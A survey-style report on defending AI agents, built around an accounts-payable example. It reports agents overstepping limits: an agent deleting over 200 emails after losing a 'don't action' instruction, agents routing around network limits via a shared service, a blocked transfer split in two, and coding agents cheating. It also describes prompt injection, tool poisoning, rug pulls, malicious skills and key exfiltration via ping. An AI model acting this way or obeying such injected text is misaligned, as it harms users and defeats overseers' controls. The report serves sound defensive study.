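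Checking an agent's actions at a boundary works only if the agent has no way around it. In *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in restricted environments, all network traffic goes through a local proxy. A firewall rejects any traffic that tries to bypass the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent starts. Before each run, automated probes attempt forbidden actions, try known ways around the limits, and confirm that permitted actions still work. If a required probe fails, the researchers discard the run and start again with a fresh sandbox. Companies could run similar probes before giving an agent real work.

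Commercial sandboxes often cover less than buyers might assume. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. When it is on, it covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the built-in file and web tools or local MCP servers. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it by default. The agent can also ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and some permission settings approve the retry automatically. Administrators can turn off both the fallback and the retries.

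Other harnesses differ widely in their sandboxing. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, judged Codex's sandbox the most serious investment in the group and found no sandbox in Mistral Vibe. Sandboxing the whole agent is more complete. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) contrasts IronClaw, which isolates the tools it runs directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server, with NemoClaw, which starts the entire agent inside a sandbox.

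The strength of the isolation also matters. Containers, which share the host computer's kernel, are easier to escape from than virtual machines, which run their own. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) treats containers as the weaker boundary and uses them only when an agent needs the computer's graphics processor.

Even a flawless sandbox allows whatever its owner has permitted. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to revise its designs after failures along permitted network routes. The EchoLeak attack got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot in a similar way. Blocking every outside address would close these routes, but few agents could then do their jobs.

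The accounts-payable agent has to reach the payment server, so the sandbox must allow that connection. A transfer to an attacker's account uses the same server, tool and credentials as a transfer to the real supplier. To stop it, a gateway or a harness rule would have to compare the account number with a supplier record that the agent can't change.

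## What can posture management, scanners and red-team platforms find in advance?

Before an agent starts work, security products can find risky settings, known software flaws, many malicious add-ons and some of the attacks its model falls for. They are much worse at finding tools that change after approval and failures that take many steps to develop.

### Posture management

Before the agent pays anyone, a company can check whether the agent can edit the supplier records that the payment rules rely on. Posture management products automate such checks. They connect to the company's cloud accounts and agent platforms and list the agents, models, tools and credentials there. They then work out what each agent can reach and compare the result with a set of rules.

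OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* page also recommends starting by identifying every AI system in use, then rating each one's risk by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and the harm it could do.

Such a product could catch a weakness like the one in Google's Vertex AI. According to OWASP, researchers found that an agent on the platform inherited broad permissions by default through a Google-managed account. They used these permissions to extract credentials, access the customer's other resources and reach restricted source code on Google's side. A rule about inherited permissions could have flagged the agent on its first day, but writing that rule required knowing that the default was dangerous.

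Posture management also can't determine how an agent will use access it needs. The accounts-payable agent has to send money, so a warning that it can send money isn't much help. An agent that an employee runs on a laptop may not appear in any account the product is connected to. Independent tests of these products are hard to find, so buyers mostly rely on vendors' claims about how many agents a product discovers.

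### Attacks that ordinary security tools address

Two prominent supply-chain incidents of 2026 involved AI companies or agent software, but the faults were familiar. According to press reports, the breach at Mercor, the training-data supplier, came through LiteLLM, open-source software that connects programs to AI models. Mercor confirmed the breach on 31 March, and Meta paused its work with the company. OWASP recommends keeping each software component at a set version, verifying signatures and scanning updates, as companies have long done for other software. Keeping a set version helps even if no scanner recognises the malicious release yet, because the company continues to run the old one.

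The Flowise attacks, reported on 7 April, exploited a flaw in how the platform handled settings for custom MCP connections that let attackers run their own code on the server. Flowise had fixed the flaw in version 3.0.6, but 12,000 to 15,000 installations were reachable from the internet when the attacks were first observed. An ordinary vulnerability scanner can match an installed version against the public catalogue of known flaws (CVEs). The catalogue covers a lot of agent software, with 99 CVEs published for MCP-related software in 2025 alone (Microsoft, 2026).

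These tools have less to work with when the harmful part of an add-on is a paragraph of plain English.

### What AI scanners inspect

Scanners for AI components inspect files and descriptions before an agent uses them. A model scanner checks whether a model file contains code that would run when a program loads it. It is less likely to find a backdoor in the weights, because they are numbers rather than code.

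An MCP scanner reads the names, descriptions and input formats that a server supplies for its tools. Attackers can put instructions in a description, a technique known as tool poisoning. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark based on real MCP servers, distinguishes this from attacks in a tool's output, because a poisoned description can mislead the agent before it calls any tool. A guardrail that reads only tool results would miss the poisoned description.

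A skill scanner inspects skills, which are reusable packages that teach an agent a task. A skill contains an instruction file, usually called SKILL.md, and often scripts, which run with the user's permissions. Public registries list tens of thousands of skills, usually with little review.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. They flagged 4,287 by searching the files for suspicious patterns and having a language model read the instructions. Running each flagged skill for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys narrowed the list to 762. Two researchers reviewed each of these and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The registries removed all 157.

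About 84% of the vulnerabilities in the malicious skills were in SKILL.md, and only 8.5% were in separate code files. Many of the SKILL.md files contained instructions to download and run a program, which a scanner can often recognise, so the 84% figure doesn't mean that most of the attacks were prompt injections. Attacks on the agent's judgement or context, such as instructions to hide something from the user, made up a third of the vulnerabilities.

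Running the flagged skills removed most false alarms but also missed some attacks. Liu and colleagues re-examined a tenth of the flagged skills they had not confirmed as malicious and found that about 2% were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. That suggests roughly 80 such attacks among all the unconfirmed skills, about half the number the study confirmed. Another 93% of the re-examined skills contained triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds, so the test couldn't show what they would do.

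### How well skill scanners work

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open-source scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 of the most downloaded harmless ones. The researchers collected 703 of the malicious skills from the wild. A language model wrote most of the others, and the researchers kept only those that caused the intended harm when an agent used them.

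| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Scanners that use a language model catch far more malicious skills because they can compare a skill's instructions with its code. But they also flag many harmless skills that install helper programs or ask for passwords for good reasons.

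Malicious skills are rare, which makes the false alarms a serious problem. If 16 in every 10,000 skills are malicious, as in the collection by Liu and colleagues, Sentry's best scanner would catch nearly all 16 but also flag about 2,300 harmless skills. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be correct. A company that reviews 20 skills a year could tolerate the false alarms, but a registry that receives hundreds a day would need another way to check them.

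*MalSkillBench* says in its abstract that the strongest scanner "collapses" on prompt injection. Its detailed results don't support this for Sentry, which caught 97.6% of the skills that relied only on malicious instructions. The description better fits Tencent's scanner, which caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions, and Cisco's fixed rules, which caught only 18.7% of attacks in instructions.

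VirusTotal did much better on the skills from the wild, catching 87.9%. Most of these 703 skills came from a few campaigns, with two accounts uploading 81% of the total. 87% of the skills delivered malware, usually disguised as a program that the user had to install first. VirusTotal recognised 99.3% of those but only 3 of the 33 skills that stole credentials. Other collections have a different mix. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined 82 skills that hid an attack behind a harmless cover story, and the two main types were credential theft and malicious installers. VirusTotal could therefore catch a much smaller share of the skills in another collection.

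Older tools worked poorly on skills. GuardDog, Datadog's scanner for malicious software packages, caught 15.4% of the malicious skills. Microsoft's OSSGadget caught 97.3% but also flagged 90% of the harmless ones. Combining a package scanner with a prompt-injection detector didn't fix this, because neither could check whether the code suited the skill's advertised purpose. For example, a remote-support tool might have a reason to connect to an unknown server, but a calculator has none.

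Sometimes even the complete skill doesn't show whether an instruction in it is harmful. *Skill-Inject* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether agents obey malicious skills, includes 41 injected instructions that could be legitimate in one company and harmful in another. To judge an instruction to back up files to an outside server, for example, a scanner would need the company's policy.

A few of the skills found in the wild attacked the agent itself. Guo and colleagues describe one that added an entry to Claude Code's settings, so that every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Deleting the skill after a scan would not necessarily remove that entry.

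### Why an approved tool can change

A scan covers only the version that the scanner read. The owner of an outside MCP server supplies the tool descriptions and runs the code behind them, and can change either at any time. Truong-Le and colleagues use the term "rug pull" for a tool that behaves well during inspection and differently after deployment. Skills that fetch instructions from a website can also change after a scan, as can packages that update automatically.

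Suppose the accounts-payable agent uses an outside service to look up exchange rates. The company scans the service in March and approves it. In May, someone takes over the service and adds an instruction to the tool's description to include the supplier's bank details with each request. The March scan was correct when the company ran it, but it doesn't cover the new instruction.

A company can reduce this risk by storing a copy of each approved description and blocking the tool until someone reviews any change. It can also lock the version of software that runs on its own computers. Neither measure covers a remote server whose description stays the same while its code changes. A digital signature doesn't solve this either, because it only shows who published a component and that nobody has altered it since, not whether the component is harmless. The company would have to limit what the agent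 can send to the server, or host its own copy.

### How red-team platforms test an agent

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-team tool, has a typical design. The tester chooses a target and a set of attack prompts. PyRIT sends the prompts, and in longer tests an attacking model rewrites them after each refusal. A scoring program, often another language model, labels each response as a refusal or a success, and PyRIT logs the exchange. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes similar parts in Nvidia's Garak, which pairs attack modules with detectors, while Promptfoo runs tests that the user defines in a configuration file.

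A red-team platform's value for an agent depends largely on whether it tests single prompts, whole conversations, tool use, or complete workflows in which memory carries over. OWASP's *Solutions Landscape* taxonomy instead groups red-teaming capabilities by stage of work. According to Dror's *The OWASP AI Red Teaming Landscape* (2026), its development stage includes tests of tool-call sequences and handovers between agents, and its assessment stage includes multi-turn attacks. Dror's company, Lasso, sells red teaming and runtime protection.

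OWASP's separate criteria for choosing a vendor come closer to what a buyer needs. According to Help Net Security, OWASP treats chatbots and agents separately. For agents, it expects tests of tool calls, poisoned memory, messages between agents, and routes by which a low-privilege agent could trigger an administrator's tool. Tests must at least preserve state between steps. The warning signs include stock lists of jailbreaks, promises of complete coverage, and tests that examine only the model's text.

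PyRIT falls short of that baseline. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a hands-on assessment by an industry body, found that the tool is strong at testing conversations but offers little for testing an agent's actions.

| What a tester wants to examine | PyRIT's support |
|---|---|
| Single prompts in bulk | Full |
| Multi-turn attacks that adapt | Full |
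| Misuse of tools | Partial: scores text about tools, not actual calls |
| Behaviour over long tasks | Partial: no built-in detection of drift |
| The agent's internal state | None |
| Coordination between several agents | None |

Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) explains that if an agent replies "I will disable the firewall", PyRIT can score the sentence but can't check whether the agent did it. Worse, an agent could refuse in its reply after a tool call has already done the damage. The Alliance recommends recording the agent's tool calls during the test and comparing them with its replies.

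In accounts payable, PyRIT could test whether the model agrees to change a supplier's bank account. To test the delayed version of the fraud, a platform would have to plant a false account number in one session, start a new session with a real invoice, and inspect the payment request.

Most of these tests also assume an attacker. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) instead generates situations in which the user means no harm but the agent's sequence of tool calls still produces an unsafe result, and it measures how much of the range of possible failures a set of tests covers. Unlike a library of jailbreaks, a test like this could reveal that the agent pays disputed invoices when an employee asks it to clear the overdue ones.

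Commercial platforms may well do more than PyRIT, but independent comparisons of them are hard to find. The Alliance assessed only PyRIT, which is free.

### When the test itself is wrong

A precise-looking score can be badly wrong. Shaw audited a benchmark that had reported a 62.8% attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In Shaw's corrected test, none of the 43 attacks succeeded, even though the model opened the content containing the injected text in 41 of them.

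The benchmark had four faults, and none of them produced an error message.

1. Most attacks never arrived. The test software planted an attack only if a text field matched one of four exact phrases. Otherwise it ran the task without the attack and still counted it as a trial. This happened to 39 of the 43 attacks.
2. The scoring ignored what the agent did with a tool. If the attacker wanted the agent to use the database, any use of the database counted as a successful attack, including the one the user had asked for. Shaw scored 258 recorded runs both ways. By tool name, 21.7% of attacks had succeeded. By the content of the calls, 1.2% had.
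3. The test blamed defences for its own gaps. Some tasks needed files that didn't exist, and the benchmark counted the resulting errors as legitimate work that the defence had blocked. Even an agent with no defence appeared to block many tasks.
4. The benchmark kept no record of individual runs, so nobody could discover the first three faults from its reports.

The 62.8% and zero figures come from separate runs with different attacks. The old test mostly repeated one crude attack, while the new one delivered a range of subtler ones. Shaw therefore says only that the reported weakness does not survive a valid test, and that a cruder or adaptive attack might still work. The new test also made only 43 attempts, so even with no successes, the true rate for those attacks could plausibly be as high as 8%.

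The faults can mislead buyers in either direction. A defence looks effective when the attacks never arrive, which helps companies selling guardrails, and companies selling tests benefit when scoring by tool name makes an agent look vulnerable. A model can also score well because it can't do the tasks. Another small model, qwen2.5-coder, failed all ten of Shaw's simple tool tasks, so Shaw treated its security as unmeasurable.

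Shaw audited only one benchmark, so it isn't clear how common these faults are. But a buyer can check for them without much expertise. The vendor should be able to show that each attack reached the agent, that the agent can finish the same tasks when nobody attacks it, and exactly which action counted as a successful attack. In accounts payable, use of the payment tool can't count as one, because the agent uses it all day. A test of the invoice fraud should count an attack as successful only when the logged payment request contains the attacker's account number.

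## Do identity products stop an agent misusing authority it was given?

Identity products can keep an agent away from systems it has no reason to use, and they make stolen credentials much harder to exploit. But they can't stop a misled agent from misusing a permission it needs for its job. Researchers have built systems that tie permissions to the task or to the source of the data. These stop many more attacks, but they often leave some legitimate work undone, and few have reached products.

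### How an agent gets its authority

The accounts-payable agent could get permission to pay suppliers in several ways.

- It could inherit the employee's session. An agent on the employee's laptop can often use whatever the employee is logged in to, and the bank has no way to distinguish the two.
- It could use a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. Several programs may share one, and its permissions stay the same whoever gives the agent its instructions.
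- It could hold an OAuth token. OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read someone's calendar. The employee consents once, and the agent receives a token for a stated range of actions, called scopes. Many apps also hold a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens without asking the employee again.
- It could use token exchange when it hands work to the second agent. The first agent swaps its token for a new one, which can cover just this payment and name both the employee and the agent acting for them. Otherwise it might have to pass on a token with all of its own permissions.

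Security engineers try to give a program only the permissions its work requires, a principle called least privilege. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, applies this principle to which tools an agent can find, whether the current step needs a tool, what values the agent supplies (such as a recipient or an amount), what data comes back, and what authority the agent passes to sub-agents.

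Companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials covering everything an employee in that role might ever need (Noyan, 2026, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*). This was a sensible compromise for people, because nobody could adjust an employee's access for each task. An agent with the same credentials has all of them available all day, including those its current task doesn't use.

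### What identity products add

Google Cloud's Agent Identity service, for example, gives each agent its own identity and a certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews automatically. Access tokens for Google's services work only with that certificate, so a thief who copies a token can't use it on another computer. A separate service stores the keys and tokens for outside tools, obtains users' consent, and lets the company revoke access. With Google's gateway and its Gemini Enterprise product, the agent never handles the user's actual credentials.

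Administrators can deny an agent particular actions or confine it to certain resources. Some companies also use just-in-time access, which issues a time-limited credential once a person or an automated workflow approves the request.

Google's logs record both the user and the agent when the agent acts for a user, but only the agent when it acts on its own authority. Suppose a colleague without payment rights asks the accounts-payable agent to release a payment. If the agent uses its own authority, the payment goes through and the log doesn't identify the colleague. If it uses authority delegated by the colleague, the payment system can reject the request, because the colleague had no payment rights to delegate. Identity products can therefore stop this kind of misuse if the company sets up the agent to act with the requester's authority.

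### A forged invoice passes every check

Suppose a criminal copies a real supplier's invoice, with the correct order number and amount, but substitutes a working bank account they control. The agent reads the invoice and requests the payment. The agent's certificate is valid, the employee has authorised it to pay suppliers, and the amount is below the limit. The request correctly passes every credential check, and the money goes to the criminal.

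This makes the agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own payment permission for a criminal who has none.

| Question | What an identity product can check | Result for the forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is acting? | The agent's credential and the user it acts for | The right agent, acting for the right employee |
| Is the action allowed? | Permissions, scopes and limits | Yes, the agent may pay suppliers |
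| Does it serve the employee's purpose? | Usually nothing | No, the employee wanted to pay the supplier |

Identity products are very good at establishing who is acting, but their checks on whether an action is allowed are only as precise as the rules someone has written. A permission to "make payments" doesn't require checking the account number against the supplier record, which would stop this fraud. An approval step can have a person judge the payment's purpose, but that person needs to see the supplier's previous account number next to the new one.

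*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested how often agents misuse permissions they legitimately hold. The researchers gave four models 100 ordinary requests and paired each with five different injected instructions, for 500 attacks per model in each of two modes. On average, 90.55% of the attacks succeeded when the agent chose its actions one at a time, and 79.05% when it planned first. Current models would probably resist more of these fixed attacks, as they did in the rebuilt incidents from ROGUE-AI, but the agents' valid credentials did not stop the attacks that succeeded.

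### Vertex AI and excessive default permissions

In March 2026, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the Vertex AI weakness included in OWASP's round-up. *Double Agents* describes how they deployed a malicious agent in a controlled environment. Each time someone called the agent, one of its tools requested the credentials of the agent's Google-managed account, known as a "service agent", from an internal Google service.

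The credentials let the researchers read every storage bucket in the customer's project and download private software images that Google uses to run the platform. The agent's default OAuth scopes also covered Gmail and Google Drive, and customers couldn't narrow them. But reaching Gmail and Drive data required a separate permission that was off by default.

A real attacker would first have had to get a malicious agent deployed or take over an existing one. The most useful control would then have been a dedicated account with only the permissions the agent needed, which Google now recommends. An agent that pays invoices, for example, does not need to read every file in the project. Binding the credentials to the agent's environment would have stopped the researchers from using them elsewhere, but the malicious agent could still have used its permissions from inside. OWASP also recommends short-lived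 credentials, which would have helped less here because the tool could fetch new ones with every call.

Google changed the deployment process and documented the default permissions more clearly. When XM Cyber, another security company, reported two related ways to take over Vertex AI's service agents, Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

Google's newer Agent Identity starts an agent with basic permissions, such as access to its own logs, sessions and memory. But Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* shows that developers have to select Agent Identity when they create the agent, or the agent runs under a service agent or service account. A company could therefore have access to Agent Identity and still run agents without it.

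### Salesloft Drift and stolen access

In the Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025, attackers used an agent's stolen access tokens and did not mislead the agent itself. Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, and customers had given it OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm MWE, attackers got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens. They could then access Salesforce directly, with the permissions customers had given Drift.

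*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the main thefts to 8–18 August. The attackers exported large amounts of customer data and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys that might let them into other systems. They also used Drift's email tokens to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

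Okta, an identity company that used Drift, was also a target. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that the attackers tried a stolen token against its Salesforce account and failed, mainly because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Drift had published its addresses, and Salesforce already let customers restrict connections this way. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) also recommends binding each token to the software that received it, as Google does for its agents. Okta sells identity products, but the failed attack is still unusually good evidence for restricting addresses, because the same attackers succeeded against many companies that held the same kind of token.

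Narrower scopes would have reduced what each token could reach. Short-lived access tokens would have helped less, since the attackers also had refresh tokens. None of these controls would stop payment of the forged invoice, because the real agent makes that payment from the right place with its own token.

### Permissions that depend on the task

Noyan's system decides which permissions an agent gets before it starts work. A fixed list limits the permissions anyone in the department may have. A small language model then reads the task description and predicts which of those permissions the task needs. Finally, rules based on company policy prohibit dangerous combinations.

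Noyan tested this on a synthetic company with six departments and 15 permissions, weighting the riskiest permissions three times as heavily as the safest. Compared with granting everything, department limits removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding the task predictions removed 84.4%, but that figure includes permissions the system was wrong to remove, and 21% of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks but granted more unnecessary ones. Noyan's standard for a deployable system, set beforehand, included leaving fewer than 10% of tasks short of a permission, and neither model met the standard.

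This would take away the accounts-payable agent's payment permission while it summarised emails. But the agent would get the permission back when it was time to pay invoices, and it would still pay the forged one.

Another option is to train the model to use only the authority a task needs. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and reduced its excess-authority errors from 4.56% to 0.79%. They recommend using this training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes.

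To stop a payment to the wrong account, a permission has to cover the values in the request as well as the tool. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system in which a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions before the agent reads any outside content. If the user asks for one payment of $100 to BillPay, the list might fix the recipient and amount and allow one use. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against the list, so an injected message can't change the recipient or repeat the transfer. If the agent needs an action that isn't on the list, another isolated model reviews the request.

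ToolFence can also require a value to come from a particular source, such as a bill the user has named. This would stop a malicious email from replacing the account number in a genuine bill. But if the bill is forged, its account number passes the check. The company would instead need to require the recipient to come from its own supplier record, which ToolFence also allows.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) starts from the company's written policy instead of the user's request. It uses a language model to extract rules from the policy, checks them with ordinary software, and enforces them on each tool call. In the paper's banking test, the important rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. This rule blocked every transfer to the attacker's account.

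The rule also blocked a legitimate payment. One task asked the agent to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill, so the rule couldn't distinguish the real bill from a forged one. A new supplier's first invoice would present the same problem. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent an injected payment to a familiar but wrong recipient, and the policy allowed it.

The rules that a language model extracts can be badly wrong. NOMOS's model turned the instruction to authenticate users before any action into a rule that blocked the tools needed to authenticate them. When Yu and colleagues tested an airline policy, only 10 of 79 candidate rules passed the checks.

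### Permissions that depend on where data came from

Information-flow control labels data and keeps the labels attached as the agent uses the data. One label records whether the source is trusted, and another records who may read the data. If the agent summarises a trusted record and an untrusted email together, the summary is labelled untrusted. Before each tool call, software checks the labels against a policy, so it can block an attack without recognising it as one.

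*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces FIDES, which also keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and schedule a meeting if one of them requests it. FIDES stores the emails where the planner can't read them. An isolated model reads them and returns only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker could still cause a false answer or a wrong date, but couldn't give the planner new instructions.

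The policy therefore has to specify which values must be trustworthy. FIDES can let a message's body depend on untrusted text but require a trusted recipient. An equivalent rule for accounts payable would let the agent take the amount from an invoice but not the account number.

The FIDES team tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. When the team applied the same policies to an ordinary agent, its completion rate on harmless banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, because the policies blocked many of its actions after it had read anything untrusted. FIDES's way of hiding text is meant to recover some of this lost work, but it also lowers the completion rate. Even without the policies, FIDES's planner completed 65% of the banking tasks.

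CaMeL separates planning from reading even more strictly. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), one model writes a program from the user's request, and another processes untrusted data but cannot change the program's steps. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that an interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. If instructions injected into an email change a recipient's address, the interpreter can block the outgoing message even though the plan included sending one.

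The table compares four designs on AgentDojo, including Progent, which uses each user request to generate rules for tool calls. The percentages show results first without the defence, then with it.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | Li and colleagues, all tasks, Qwen3-max |
| CaMeL | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 43.1% | Li and colleagues, same test |
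| NOMOS | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% | Yu and colleagues, banking tasks, Gemma 4 26B |
| Progent | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% | Yu and colleagues, same test |

Both teams compared their own design with someone else's, which may favor the newer systems. CaMeL did better in its original evaluation. Yu and colleagues report that its main configuration completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without CaMeL, although the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across six models. The banking test had only 16 harmless tasks, so NOMOS's lower completion rate could be due to chance. Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent involved requests to pay a bill without naming the account, so Progent had nothing to check the recipient against.

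The zeros also apply only to these attacks. In a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, 29.4% still succeeded against ToolFence, down from 76.3%. ToolFence seems much faster than CaMeL. On the tasks that Li and colleagues timed, agents took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence and 12.95 times as long with CaMeL.

### Which ideas have reached products

FIDES has come closest to ordinary use. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company had added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers have to turn on. If a developer forgets to label a source, the framework treats its content as trusted and public. Once untrusted text enters the agent's context, the rest of the run normally counts as untrusted, although Microsoft's version can hide the text from the main model.

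Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar labels in GitHub's MCP server and experimental support for them in the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI. That support doesn't yet cover all tools or other companies' servers. In an example with no attacker, Alex asks an agent to answer two emails, one from Priya with confidential sales figures and one from Marco, who wants the figures. Because the agent has read both emails, its reply carries a label that allows only Alex to read it, and the software won't send it to Marco without review.

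Task-based permissions are less developed in products. Just-in-time access and cloud roles are common, but Noyan points out that they grant access based on a session or an identity, not on what the task involves. Li and colleagues have released ToolFence's code, which a company could try but would have to integrate and maintain itself.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general case for these designs. It argues that systems should treat an agent's model as an operating system treats a program, applying the same checks whether an action comes from an attacker, a mistake or the model's own goals. It predicts that persistent attackers will keep defeating defences that depend on the model's judgement, as attackers did with earlier image classifiers.

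The paper analyses eleven real attacks on products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude Code. All eleven involved information flowing somewhere it shouldn't, but only six involved excessive permissions, according to the paper's summary. In the Claude Code attack, a hidden instruction told the agent to read secret keys and send them out with the network command "ping", which it could run without approval. Narrower permissions could have blocked that command, but a rule about where secret keys may go would also have covered other commands the developers hadn't considered.

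One of three unsolved difficulties is the mixing of instructions and data, which makes prompt injection possible. Banning agents from following any instructions found in data would make them much less useful, because they often have to learn a procedure from a web page or manual. Even perfect separation of instructions from data wouldn't expose a forged invoice, which can mislead an agent with a false account number without containing any instructions.

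Writing the policy is also difficult. Users describe tasks in ordinary language, and a phrase like "don't share sensitive data" doesn't specify what counts as sensitive, so the software has to work it out. The right permissions may also change halfway through a task. A language model can draft the rules, but nobody can prove that the draft matches what the user meant.

The last is tracking information through the model. When a model combines several sources, the software can't determine which of them influenced the answer, so it has to apply all their labels. After enough steps, almost everything the agent produces may be labeled untrusted and confidential. People can approve exceptions, but too many requests would bring back the approval fatigue these systems are supposed to reduce. Verifying sources doesn't fully solve this either, because a criminal who has taken over a supplier's real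 mailbox can use it to send their own account number.

The paper also answers the objection that capable agents will eventually break out of any system meant to contain them. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents got around their network limits through a shared service for downloading software, which could make outside requests for them. The researchers argue that this happened because the checks didn't cover the shared service, which was a faulty implementation and not proof that containment can't work. That is a reasonable reading of one incident, but companies would have to find every such indirect route before their agents do, which would be hard.

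## Can products detect an agent that drifts from its task?

Products can limit the damage from some kinds of drift, but there is little public evidence that any can reliably detect when an agent has drifted from its task. Goal drift is gradual, so each step may look like ordinary work. The instruction the agent is breaking may also no longer be in its context.

### How an agent drifts

An agent can drift in at least four ways:

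- It loses an instruction. The model gives an early rule less weight as the context grows, or the harness replaces the conversation with a summary that leaves the rule out.
- A sub-goal replaces the goal. An agent told to build up cash so that it can pay suppliers on time keeps holding the cash after the payments fall due.
- It persists past an obstacle or a limit. When the payment tool rejects a transfer of 120,000, the agent sends two of 60,000.
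- An attacker steers it slowly, with text spread over many emails or web pages.

Only slow steering needs an attacker, and most of the harmful incidents in ROGUE-AI had none.

Suppose an employee tells the accounts-payable agent to pay the overdue invoices but leave the disputed ones until the employee has looked at them.

1. The agent lists the overdue invoices.
2. It reads several hundred emails about them, which fills its context.
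3. The harness summarises the conversation. The summary gives the task as "clear the overdue invoices" and the number remaining.
4. The agent pays the invoices one at a time. Each payment goes to a known supplier, for the amount on the invoice, and is under the limit.

The agent has permission for every step, and a gateway that checked each payment against its rules would allow them all. Only someone who compared the payments with a sentence the agent no longer has could see the mistake.

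### Instructions lost in a summary

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records her explanation that the agent lost the instruction when the harness compacted its context. If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, weeks of good behaviour there were weak evidence of how the agent would behave on the real one.

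In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the case with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Once the agent's context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised it, and a scripted message such as "continue" restarted the work without approving anything. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. This happened in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the approval rule and 28 of the 75 where it left the rule out. Repeating the rule after the summary cut the number of sessions with deletions to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam.

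Stronger models also lose rules when they summarize their work. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had coding agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and the tenth left out about two. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules and those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51, although both models had instructions from the harness to keep constraints.

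The same team examined summaries from 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6% of users' requests for features, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a feature request from the files it has already written, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. An agent doesn't necessarily break a rule that its summary omits. In the rebuilding tests, cheating began before the first summary, so missing rules can't explain why agents started.

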